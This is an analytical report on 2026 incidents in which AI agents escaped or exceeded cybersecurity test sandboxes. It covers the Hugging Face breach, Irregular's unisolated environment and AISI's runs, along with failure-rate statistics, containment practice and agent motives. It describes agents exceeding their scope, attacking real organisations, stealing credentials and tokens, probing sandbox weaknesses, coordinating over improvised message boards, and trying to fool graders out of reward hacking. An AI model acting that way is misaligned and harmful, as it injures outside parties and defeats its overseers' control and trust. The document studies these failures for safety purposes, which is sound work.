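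The shared supplier does not explain the agents' conduct, however. Four different companies trained these models, and models from each attacked real systems once the connection was open. Irregular plays this down, arguing that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour because the domain was so poorly protected that most frontier models would have found it easy to exploit. That argument is fair for capabilities but much weaker for behaviour. The ease of a break-in does not explain why a model attempted it, and Anthropic found large differences between its own models in this respect.

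Irregular's position lies between the isolated-mistake and early-warning readings. It believes that applying existing safeguards better could have prevented most incidents of this kind, but that this may no longer hold as models become stronger. It has disabled the affected test and reviewed the logs. It is also expanding manual review and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

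Outsiders have little means of checking these repairs. Woodward, a critic quoted by The Record, objected that the post gave no dates, didn't name who was responsible for the corrections and set no criteria for verifying them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. Irregular says there are no active issues but acknowledges that its audit is still under way, so the assurance can cover only what the firm has found so far. Irregular's Omer Nevo was more candid, telling CTech that "we still have a lot to improve".

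### Failures without Irregular

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own sandboxes, and AISI ran its test itself, so ITPro was wrong to report in August that all the incidents then known involved Irregular's test environment.

OpenAI's statement of 4 August adds detail to the AISI case. The agents had to work through three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. Their instructions identified the networks they could attack and several systems that were out of scope, but did not say how they could use the open internet. AISI counted 19 events in which agents overstepped. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the test.

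GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public view, and it registered accounts with outside services. It also placed attack code on a public server. The code was meant for software inside the exercise, the set-up did not work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server. The episode did little apparent harm, but agents from separate developers affected one another through the open internet without anyone planning it.

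AISI also noticed the misuse much sooner. Its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. In the January case at Irregular, roughly seven months passed before anyone knew. Both tests gave agents a route to the internet, but AISI knew that its route was open.

Sandboxes have also failed during training. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet restriction, well after the developers had begun the repairs that followed the July attack.

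The table lists the failures in cybersecurity tests during 2026, ordered by event date where known. "Missing boundary" means a misconfiguration left internet access open.

| Date of event | Date disclosed | Who ran the test | Kind of failure | Harm | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Early September | Anthropic, with Irregular | Missing boundary | Administrator access to an outside system; one person's information read | Anthropic, in August |
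| From April (three incidents) | 30 July | Anthropic, with Irregular | Missing boundary | Three organisations entered; user data copied and an account deleted; malicious package installed on 15 systems | Anthropic, in July |
| May | 18 September | Irregular, testing Google's Gemini | Missing boundary | Three companies' systems entered; reportedly no data taken | Irregular told Google in late July |
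| By late July | 4 August | Irregular, testing OpenAI models | Missing boundary | One website exploited and its credentials used | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
| By late July | 5 August | Meta, with Irregular | Missing boundary | One outside service exploited; reported changes to internal systems unconfirmed | Irregular told affected developers in late July |
| 9–13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | OpenAI | Broken boundary | Hugging Face's servers entered; credentials and private code taken | Hugging Face |
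| 25–28 July | 4 August | AISI | Exceeded scope | Real people targeted; outside accounts and services misused | AISI's security monitoring |

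## Are the failures becoming more frequent, or only more often disclosed?

The public learned of every failure in the table above between 16 July and 18 September 2026. The number of failures that people hear about is the number of test runs, multiplied by the chance that a run fails and by the share of failures that somebody finds and publishes. A rise in any of the three would produce a cluster like this one, but only a rise in the chance of failure would mean that agents are becoming harder to contain, as the early-warning reading predicts.

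### Old events, new disclosures

The cases happened at various times from January to July. Anthropic's January case took more than seven months to become public, and Google's May case took about four. The attack on Hugging Face and the AISI case each became public after about a week.

Most of the bunching is due to a single search. Five of the seven entries in the table were found through the review that Anthropic began in July and the warnings that Irregular then sent to other developers. Without that search, those five might still be unnoticed in log files. Monitoring caught the other two within days, so they would probably have become known anyway.

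This makes the cluster largely an effect of disclosure, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is steady. The best evidence on the rate is Anthropic's later, wider search, which included all of its Frontier Red Team's records and found nothing comparable from before January 2026. Anthropic began cybersecurity tests in February 2025, so if the search reached back that far, almost a year of testing passed without a comparable break-in. That would be consistent with a real increase, but also with nobody having left a connection open before January, or with too few runs for a rare event to turn up.

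Disclosure also still lags behind incidents. In early September, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers with roughly 20 edits in the previous ten years. Von Arx and three colleagues had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

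Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, suspects in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the known cases are "just the tip of the iceberg". Green points to several outside forensic projects that keep finding traces of agents on public websites, including the security firm SentinelOne's work on Hugging Face. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) cite another laboratory's finding that, as early as March, agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks probed public data providers for weaknesses when normal retrieval failed.

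Some of these agents may have had permission to use the internet, in which case they exceeded their scope without crossing a barrier. Outsiders can also find only the traces that agents leave in public view, not those on private servers, so the forensic work can show that the official record is incomplete but not by how much. More old cases may well emerge because AISI is auditing its own past tests too, so a rising count this autumn would be weak evidence about how this autumn's agents behave.

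### METR's 44 incidents

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, before the July publicity, documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* explains where the 44 incidents came from. METR took 18 from its own capability tests, choosing the ones that looked most interesting in a quick review. Those tests had produced more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating. METR found another 24 by having a language model search public documents. Companies taking part in the assessment shared the last two anonymously.

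Of the 24 incidents drawn from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. A developer that published nothing about its agents' misconduct would have added nothing to this part of the count, so the numbers should not be read as a ranking of developers. METR also warns that it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

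The 44 cases are also not all sandbox failures. METR believes that most of the 24 public cases happened during real use, and the list includes agents that faked results as well as agents that escaped their environments. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* takes the count as proof that the attack on Hugging Face was not a one-off. That is fair, since the list shows that misconduct of this general kind was common before July's headlines drew attention to it. But there is no earlier list, gathered in the same way, to compare it with.

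METR also observes that none of the 44 agents managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. Whether a failure becomes known therefore depends heavily on whether anyone reads the logs, and far more people have been reading them since July.

One study tried to separate the frequency of incidents from the attention they receive. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, a second-hand summary, describes a review of more than 180,000 transcripts that users had posted publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. Credible incidents of scheming, in which an AI system covertly works against its user, rose 4.9-fold over the period, while online discussion of scheming rose 1.7-fold. Relative to discussion, incidents rose about 2.9-fold, an increase that greater attention does not explain. But the study is at best suggestive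 here, because far more people may have been using agents by March than in October, and because it covers released products, which have safeguards that many test environments lack.

### More runs

Anthropic's first cybersecurity test, in February 2025, had 40 capture-the-flag challenges. By July 2026, the company had 141,006 runs to review. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reports that OpenAI's July tests alone launched tens of thousands of agents.

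Growth on that scale could take a developer from never seeing a failure to expecting one in every round of tests, without any change in its agents. If each run has a probability *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Irregular gave one in 10,000 as the upper limit for real attacks in its advanced simulations. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure is about 4% in 400 runs (ten attempts at each of 40 challenges) and 95% in 30,000 runs.

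The same arithmetic applies to a clean record. If *n* independent runs produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. For example, 400 runs without a failure are compatible with a rate of 0.75%. Developers tested earlier models far less, so the lack of known failures in those models is weak evidence that they were safer.

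An agent that breaks into a company's server does the same harm whether or not the failure rate per run has risen. If developers keep increasing the number of tests they run, a constant rate will produce a growing number of victims, which is a reason to change containment practice even if agents are no more dangerous than before.

### Failures per run

AISI's July test provides the best-documented failure rate from real systems. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models, partly to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. Internet access was on and the developers' cyber classifiers were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

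Models overstepped in ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2%. With so few runs the true rate is uncertain, and a standard calculation (the Wilson interval) gives a 95% range of about 4.5% to 14.4%. The rate also varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of its 35 runs (3%) and Mythos 5 in nine of its 43 (21%). The other five models had no recorded case in a combined 44 runs, but by the rule above their true rate could still be nearly 7%.

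The institute later tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, again with the classifiers off but this time with every target simulated. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs Astra, without being asked, completed a supply-chain attack (one through software that other people rely on) against targets outside its scope. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

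Neither result is a rate of sandbox escape, because the agents in the July test had internet access by design and the Astra test had no real boundary to cross. A sandbox fails when the boundary is open or breakable and the agent goes through it. AISI's tests measure roughly how often an agent goes through when given the opportunity. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs in 141,006, or 0.004%, a figure that depends on both conditions. That is why it is nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's 8.2%, and why the two figures can't be used to judge which laboratory is safer.

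An error in the prompt may also have raised AISI's July figure, because in some runs it led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope. Agents overstepped even in runs where they had everything they needed, so the error doesn't fully explain the figure.

The Astra result suggests that newer models fail more often, since it compares two generations from one developer and shows a more than fourfold rise. An anecdote from OpenAI also suggests this, and it involves a real sandbox. A model had to improve the training of a small language model and report its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The public instructions for the task told participants to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox so that it could post there. OpenAI reports that earlier models were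 less persistent and gave up on that step.

By contrast, newer models were less often willing to take a severely harmful action when Anthropic tested them in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. The rate was about 80% for Mythos 5 and roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do on the real internet.

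OpenAI's assessment of Astra is hard to reconcile with AISI's. Astra's system card describes it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, based on evidence that includes a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Socket objects that the launch announcement left out the less favourable independent findings, although the system card describes them. In the independent tests, Astra sometimes asked for permission and continued without getting it.

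Both claims could be true. A model may keep to its instructions more reliably in everyday programming and still be more dangerous when its task is to attack something and no classifier is monitoring it. The second setting matters more for sandbox failures because most of the known break-ins happened in cybersecurity tests.

In an earlier measurement, AISI counted an attempt to cheat whenever a model took an out-of-scope or expressly forbidden action to reach its goal in a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports rates of 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Every model AISI tested cheated at least some of the time. AISI published those numbers on the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, four days before AISI's own agents began targeting real people.

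Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, expects the pressure on sandboxes to grow. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because the agents inside them will be far more capable within six months. Her forecast assumed that future agents would have the same motivations. Anthropic's newer models are some evidence that developers can change those motivations, though Astra is some reason to doubt that they will do so every time.

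Even a clear rise in failures per run would be hard to interpret, because the runs have changed. Anthropic's seven bad runs each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Longer runs give an agent more opportunities to go wrong, so failures per run could rise while failures per hour stayed flat. Tasks have changed too, because testers need harder ones as models improve. In its July tests, OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that none of its models had ever solved, although those made up only 22% of the test. Adding more such tasks would probably have raised the failure rate for any of these models.

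### One failure or hundreds?

Calculating a rate requires deciding what to count. Lemieux and Abouzeid define an incident as one documented departure from a rule, by a single agent or a coordinated group. They define an evaluation run as one execution of a task, and a complex as a set of incidents that share an organisation, an environment and a chronology. Under these definitions, the attack on Hugging Face can be a single incident even though about 700 agents joined it. They code 18 incidents but don't estimate how often incidents happen, because the record is "selected by disclosure".

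The start of an incident is just as debatable. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) classifies OpenAI's problems in May and June as precursor signals. Yet agents had reached the internet by 26 May, which is a sandbox failure by any ordinary definition. Counting those events separately would add to OpenAI's total and date its first failure more than a month earlier.

The choice matters because the formulas above assume independent runs, and runs that share an environment or exchange messages are not independent. Suppose that runs come in batches of 1,000, that each batch shares one environment, that one environment in every 1,000 has a connection left open, and that 10% of the agents in such an environment attack something real. The average is still one failure per 10,000 runs. But 30,000 runs are now only 30 batches, so the chance of seeing any failure drops from 95%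 to about 3%, and a batch with an open connection produces about 100 failures together.

A shared cause can make the problem look larger or smaller than it is. The break-ins through Irregular's test environments, for instance, are closer to one bad batch than to four independent warnings. Thirty clean batches, on the other hand, are compatible with about one environment in ten being faulty, which in this example would mean one failure per 100 runs, but treating those 30,000 clean runs as independent would put the upper limit at one in 10,000, a hundred times too low.

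Communication between agents has a similar effect, and it also changes the rate itself. In AISI's July test, one agent left instructions and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, mostly from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the true uncertainty around 8.2% must be wider than the interval. Redwood Research notes that the OpenAI agents on the message board were supposed to be isolated from one another. Through the board, hundreds of agents could learn a method that one of them had discovered.

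This kind of dependence can arise quickly. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* placed 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in separate containers on an offline network. Half of them lacked a key they needed. A single line in the configuration mentioned a shared message board, and 62 seconds after the first agent started, an agent without a key had posted a request there. Eleven of the 35 agents without keys eventually asked for them on the board, and all 35 read what others had written. The experimenters had supplied the board, whereas OpenAI's agents had to improvise theirs, so the result is better evidence of how readily agents use a shared channel than of how readily they invent one. But it does show that running agents in separate containers doesn't guarantee that the runs are statistically independent.

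### The missing figure

Settling the question would require each model's rate of sandbox failures per run, measured with the same tasks, time limits, network access and detection method. If that rate rose from one generation to the next, failures would be becoming more frequent in the sense the early-warning reading requires. If it stayed flat, more testing and more searching would be enough to explain the failures reported in 2026. Because runs can share an environment, the rate would also have to be reported with the number of separate environments as well as the number of runs.

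Observation alone would take a long time to show whether failures are becoming more frequent. To distinguish a failure rate of one in 10,000 from twice that rate at the usual level of statistical confidence, a developer would need roughly 230,000 independent runs of each model. About 40 runs of each would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Simulated tests that offer the agent an obvious way out are therefore the practical way to compare models, although they measure only what an agent does with an opening, not how often real sandboxes have one.

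The second part could come from records that developers already keep. METR has asked for systematic logging of incidents and for outside investigators to be able to run automated classifiers over training data, partly to learn how often similar behaviour occurred in training. Since Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs, any published rate should include an estimate of how many failures the search would miss. Developers could perhaps estimate this by planting known examples and counting how many the search finds.

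## Would ordinary security practice have prevented them?

Many security engineers blame the sandbox failures of 2026 on security gaps rather than on the agents that used them, because people created the gaps and could have closed them. If the engineers are right, the failures happened mainly because AI developers neglected rules that security staff elsewhere already knew.

### The engineers' case

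Horatau (2026), a security engineer, makes this argument most fully in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. He thinks OpenAI took a model trained to find and exploit flaws, told it to be persistent, and ran it in an environment that wasn't built for hostile code. His main example is the package service, which was connected to the internet and open to every agent. Because many agents shared one credential, the service could not tell them apart.

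Horatau compares this with web browsers. After more than 30 years of trouble with sandboxes, browser makers assume that any sandbox will eventually fail, so they add other barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. He argues that OpenAI did not make that assumption. He also objects to treating the attack as a measure of the model's ability, because almost everything the agents achieved also depended on the environment.

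Others had reached similar conclusions in July. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents never needed a live package service, because they could have requested packages from a person or another agent outside the sandbox, who would have put them in a read-only location. Cluley (2026), in *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*, holds OpenAI responsible rather than its models, and thinks tests of hacking ability should have no internet access. Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos agrees in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*. In the same article, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, calls OpenAI "maybe a little sloppy".

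Before the July escape, OpenAI also had recent evidence that a sandbox can leak. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the escape "a classic containment failure" and cites a weakness that the security firm Check Point found in ChatGPT's sandbox. That sandbox blocked web requests but still allowed the lookups that turn website names into addresses, and data could leave through those lookups. OpenAI fixed the weakness in February.

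OpenAI also had expertise in this area. On 1 July one of its engineers, Abhishek Bhardwaj, gave a public talk on sandbox design. According to The Stack, he warned that a model might try to take control of its machine out of excessive helpfulness, and he recommended small virtual machines over containers. OpenAI made these virtual machines compulsory for all its research sandboxes on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. They might not have prevented the attack, because the agents reached the internet through the package service, and a stronger machine boundary does not close that route.

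Other people made some of the ordinary mistakes. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, Kyle Ryan of the security start-up Pensar calls the intrusion "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". Hugging Face's tools had flagged the activity as an attack but did not alert a person in time, and one stolen credential gave access to several systems. Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that an unknown person made a similar mistake by setting up the application on Modal and leaving it open to anyone on the internet.

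### Is the dramatic version good publicity?

Some critics suspect OpenAI told a story about a dangerous machine because it was more flattering than one about poor security. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called the July statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, thought both companies came out of it looking suspiciously good. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, pointed out that saying a model "went rogue" shifts the blame from the company to the model.

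*Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who also called the announcement marketing. But she thought it made the incident seem less serious, because OpenAI presented a break-in as a partnership with the victim.

The claim that OpenAI staged or invented the attack is very hard to defend. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* welcomes scepticism but finds that Hugging Face's evidence supports a severe breach with little human involvement. The SANS author had advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone independent corroborated it. In August, Wijk and colleagues largely corroborated it using OpenAI's own records.

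After the incident, OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks, Fortune (2026) reported. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that no company would invent an incident that made it stop training, but promises to retract this if OpenAI turns out to have had another reason for the pause.

The milder charge, that OpenAI framed a real failure to its own advantage, is more plausible. The phrase "went rogue" leaves out several human decisions, including letting the agents continue after the 27 June alert. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton calls the stunt theory "ridiculous" but accepts that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' ability. He doubts the benefit outweighs the damage of admitting it lost control of them.

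Some of OpenAI's messages were less dramatic, however. In *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), Malwarebytes interpreted OpenAI's 28 July update as presenting the attack as an isolated event. That is somewhat stronger than the wording Astral Codex Ten quotes, in which OpenAI said it had found nothing else of similar severity or scale. In the same update, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used exposed credentials during other tests.

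Some of the critics sell security products, which gives them a motive to exaggerate how much better security would have helped. That is a good reason to check their claims, but the motive matters less once someone has checked them.

### Which rules did the testers break?

The engineers' argument is easier to assess one rule at a time. The table lists the main rules the testers broke, with a judgement of what would have happened if they had followed each one.

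| Failure | Rule | Likely effect of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Leave hostile code no route to the internet, even through another service | Closes every route out that the agents are known to have used |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Give each agent its own credential, with few rights | Delays the agents |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Stop a run when it compromises a system outside the test | Delays the agents, unless the stop leads to a wider review |
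| Attack on OpenAI, 19 July | Patch publicly known flaws | Closes one of two routes |
| Tests at Irregular | Check that an isolated network really is isolated | Prevents every break-in |
| AISI's test | Allow only the addresses the task needs, and say how agents may use them | Prevents some of the actions |

The engineers are right about the tests at Irregular. If anyone had tried to reach an outside website from the test environment before the run, they would have found the open connection.

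They are probably right about the package service too. Without an internet connection, the service could not have provided a way out, however many flaws it had. OpenAI's other network controls blocked the one direct attempt it describes, on 9 July, which suggests the rest of the boundary was sound.

But the rule has to be strict. OpenAI also ran a centrally controlled web cache that gave some research tasks access to internet content. The agents that set up a relay program on Hugging Face in May reached the site through this cache.

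OpenAI more or less tested whether fixing the shared credential would have been enough when it removed the credential from new workloads in early July. According to its timeline, agents built another message board on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, using requests that required no login. An engineer could fairly reply that a service anyone can write to breaks the same rule even more badly, but the obvious fix still gained OpenAI very little time.

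The known but unpatched flaw in the Linux kernel matters less than some accounts imply. WeLiveSecurity, describing OpenAI's conference talk in August, lists it among the steps the agents took to reach Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report dates its use to 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, so patching it could not have prevented that attack. Patching might have limited the attack on OpenAI, but other agents regained administrator access the same day with the stolen signing key. The real lapse was that nobody noticed the key's theft for six days. Horatau instead blames the clean-up after the first takeover for leaving the key where agents could read it, but the agents stole it a week after that clean-up.

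The alert of 27 June shows that somebody was monitoring the environment, although Keirstead had suspected that nobody was, so the failure was in the response. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied on a risk judgement made when the test began. Alabi thinks testers should reassess a long run whenever the model gains a new capability. By that standard, OpenAI should have reassessed the run once the agents had turned a package service into a route to the rest of the network.

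OpenAI has since tightened its rules, and staff must now pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune. This rule would have stopped the June run only if responders had no longer accepted "it's a hacking test" as an explanation. Willison sympathises somewhat with the people who missed the earlier signs, because a few agents leaving messages in filenames are easy to overlook among so many. I think that is a reasonable defence of what happened in May, but it does not excuse the decision on 27 June.

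The engineers' argument fits AISI's test least well. A list of permitted addresses would have blocked some of the agents' actions, but the agents also misused GitHub, which testers might well have put on the list if they wanted agents to download tools. OpenAI reports that AISI has identified the lack of instructions about internet use as a possible contributing cause, but clearer instructions would have helped only to the extent that the agents followed them.

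### Flaws that nobody knew about

No patching schedule protects against zero-days, and OpenAI's agents exploited at least four of them in one commercial product, the package service, between 26 June and 13 July. In *What went wrong*, Gold (2026) quotes Georgetown analyst Jessica Ji, who concludes that testers must search their systems thoroughly for weaknesses. Her advice is sensible, but even a thorough search may miss some weaknesses.

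Horatau's rule is a better answer, because anyone who assumes that the package service will fail doesn't need to know how it will fail. The zero-days therefore refute the simple claim that OpenAI should have kept its software up to date, but not the claim that it should have cut the service off from the internet.

The failed repair in early July is harder for the engineers to explain, because OpenAI's own incident responders made it and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. Responders normally try to remove an intruder and keep it out, but here the company itself soon started new copies of the intruder. Horatau would say the repair was incomplete, and it was. But the responders were working under pressure and knew only part of what had happened, and ordinary security practice includes repairs made in those conditions.

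OpenAI also does not seem to have known that it was taking a large risk. In its technical report, it says the tests ran "in a secure environment", with controls that balanced security and usefulness according to its understanding of the threat at the time. That understanding was wrong, but misjudging a threat is a different fault from knowingly breaking a rule.

The training failure on 20 September came 25 days after OpenAI published its plan for stronger network controls, which counts against the view that these failures were isolated mistakes. But this is only one case, and OpenAI said in August that some of the work was still under way.

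"Ordinary security practice" can mean what experts recommend or what most organisations do. Horatau writes that most mid-sized organisations would recognise these faults in their own systems. He means this as evidence that the incident was unremarkable, but if he is right, OpenAI's security was roughly normal and still did not contain its agents.

OpenAI accepts that agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", but expects groups of them to find and exploit a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment. On that view, the mistakes were ordinary, but developers must now make far fewer of them. Shea-Blymyer similarly says in The Next Web's article that such holes are now so easy to find that "an AI system can accidentally discover them".

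### Preventable but not isolated

Even if every failure broke a known rule, the failures might not be isolated. An available step could have stopped each one, and their causes could still be related. If the same bolt comes loose on aircraft at five airlines, a mechanic could have prevented each fault by tightening it, but the airlines would still need to find out why nobody was checking that bolt.

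The Irregular case was similar. The open connection was a single fault at one supplier, but four of its customers apparently failed in their oversight too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the best-funded companies in the industry, and none of them seems to have noticed from its own records before late July that its models had reached real companies.

OpenAI's own sandboxes also failed because people trusted a boundary without testing whether something inside could get round it. When well-resourced organisations repeat a basic error, the cause is unlikely to be one careless engineer. The organisations may have treated tests as less dangerous than released products. OpenAI says its chain-of-thought monitoring had historically focused on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research workloads. Irregular's tight deadlines may also have contributed.

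However, a shared security fault does not by itself show anything new about AI. InfoQ's *Swarm of OpenAI Agents Exploit Artifactory Zero-Day to Escape Sandbox* (2026) finds systemic weaknesses in how AI developers test hacking ability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* instead finds the systemic risk in the behaviour of unconstrained agents. Both draw on much the same series of incidents, but we can't choose between their explanations from those incidents alone, because every one involved both a weak boundary and an agent that crossed it.

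Skilled human intruders could probably also have escaped through the package service, since the researchers quoted by The Next Web consider the techniques old and within reach of any capable team. To that extent, the sandbox's weakness had nothing to do with AI. But a human team hired to test OpenAI's systems would have had no reason to then attack Hugging Face, and poor isolation does not explain why the agents did.

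### What would follow for policy

If the engineers are right, governments and developers mostly need to enforce rules that already exist. Developers could keep testing models without production safeguards, as long as the test environment has no route out. A pause after a failure would need to last only as long as the repairs, and sandbox failures would not be a reason to slow AI development itself. The main drawback would be inconvenience. Ji suggests, for example, that companies might have to fly engineers to a data centre to connect to a test directly instead of running it in the cloud.

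An ordinary cause would not justify a lenient response. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Combs, compares OpenAI to a chemical company whose product has eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood. He says people would not marvel at the chemical but would demand accountability and stronger protection against future spills.

Liability is one way to provide it. The Next Web cites Ilia Kolochenko, a data-protection lawyer who expects the operator of an AI system to be fully liable for the damage it causes. Criminal law may be harder to apply because, as Hutchins notes, the offence generally requires someone to break in knowingly. Marcus also wants developers held liable, although he expects many more incidents, so one can support liability without believing the failures were isolated mistakes.

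Enforcement would also need an agreed measure of a good sandbox. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder reports finding only one scheme that comes close, the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy. The taxonomy appeared in March 2026 and is still under review. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, including the network boundary and credential handling, and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. A rule that an agent can ignore scores 1, while a layer scores 4 if the thing it protects does not exist inside the sandbox.

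He tried to score OpenAI's sandbox from the companies' early statements but mostly could not, because the companies had said too little. He tentatively gave the network boundary a 2, meaning that software enforced it but an operator could reconfigure it. The scheme also doesn't measure how quickly a warning reaches someone who can act on it, so a sandbox could score highly and still let an attack run for days.

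## What do the failures show about the agents?

A gap in a sandbox causes no harm until something goes through it. On the early-warning reading, agents found the gaps in 2026 because they were trying to get past the sandboxes' restrictions, and more capable agents will find more gaps. Better engineering may be enough if a rare accident caused this behavior, but if ordinary training caused it, agents will try to get past the restrictions in every sandbox that developers build.

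The July attack offers by far the most evidence. OpenAI reviewed millions of training and test runs for misconduct, and an independent team, Wijk and colleagues, analysed the records of about 1,300 runs, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI blames four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals. The explanation of how these patterns arose in training comes from OpenAI alone, because the independent team did not investigate it.

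### Tasks without a solution

*ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes 898 tasks built from real flaws in popular software. Some of those flaws are useless to an attacker. The agent that started the main message board had concluded that the flaw in its task was one of these, because the program discarded the faulty code's output.

The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. These tasks were about 47 times as likely to come up there as tasks that at least one model had solved.

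An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That is well above the 198 that went unsolved, so either the estimate is too high or OpenAI's models got some correct flags by unintended routes. The second explanation is quite possible, because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, not how the agent got it.

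A hopeless task was not enough by itself to make an agent use the board. If OpenAI spread its tens of thousands of agents evenly over the tasks, more than 4,000 of them had a task that no model had ever solved, but only about 1,200 agents used the board. Persistence seems to have made much of the difference. OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to take part, and it had given some of them far more than its customers can buy. It also reports that agents turned to more forbidden methods as they went on. But an agent that runs for days also has more time to find the board by chance, so the link with effort is weaker evidence than it looks.

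Broken tasks also played a part in o1-preview's escape in 2024, two of Anthropic's four incidents and some of AISI's runs. Anthropic's replay with a working way to quit is still the best evidence that they matter, because it was an experiment, whereas OpenAI's figures are correlations. But not every failure involved a broken task. Gemini seems to have entered at least one company's systems simply because the company shared a name with its target.

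### Any route to a passing score

The agents could have cheated without attacking Hugging Face. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce a correct answer for any task.

The agents did not think that would be enough, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would check their records to see whether they had used the intended flaw. So they looked for ways to fool the grader. Some tried to swap the target program for an easier one, while others tried to alter their own records or learn how the grading software worked. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these attempts.

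The agents were guarding against a grader check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include, so the flags they already had would have passed. According to OpenAI, the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking a solution or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely.

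The agents had a very narrow goal, a passing score, but its narrowness did not limit what they would do to reach it. Protecting the answers better would not have stopped the agents, who already had them. A simpler grader would not have helped much either, because the agents were reacting to a grader they had imagined.

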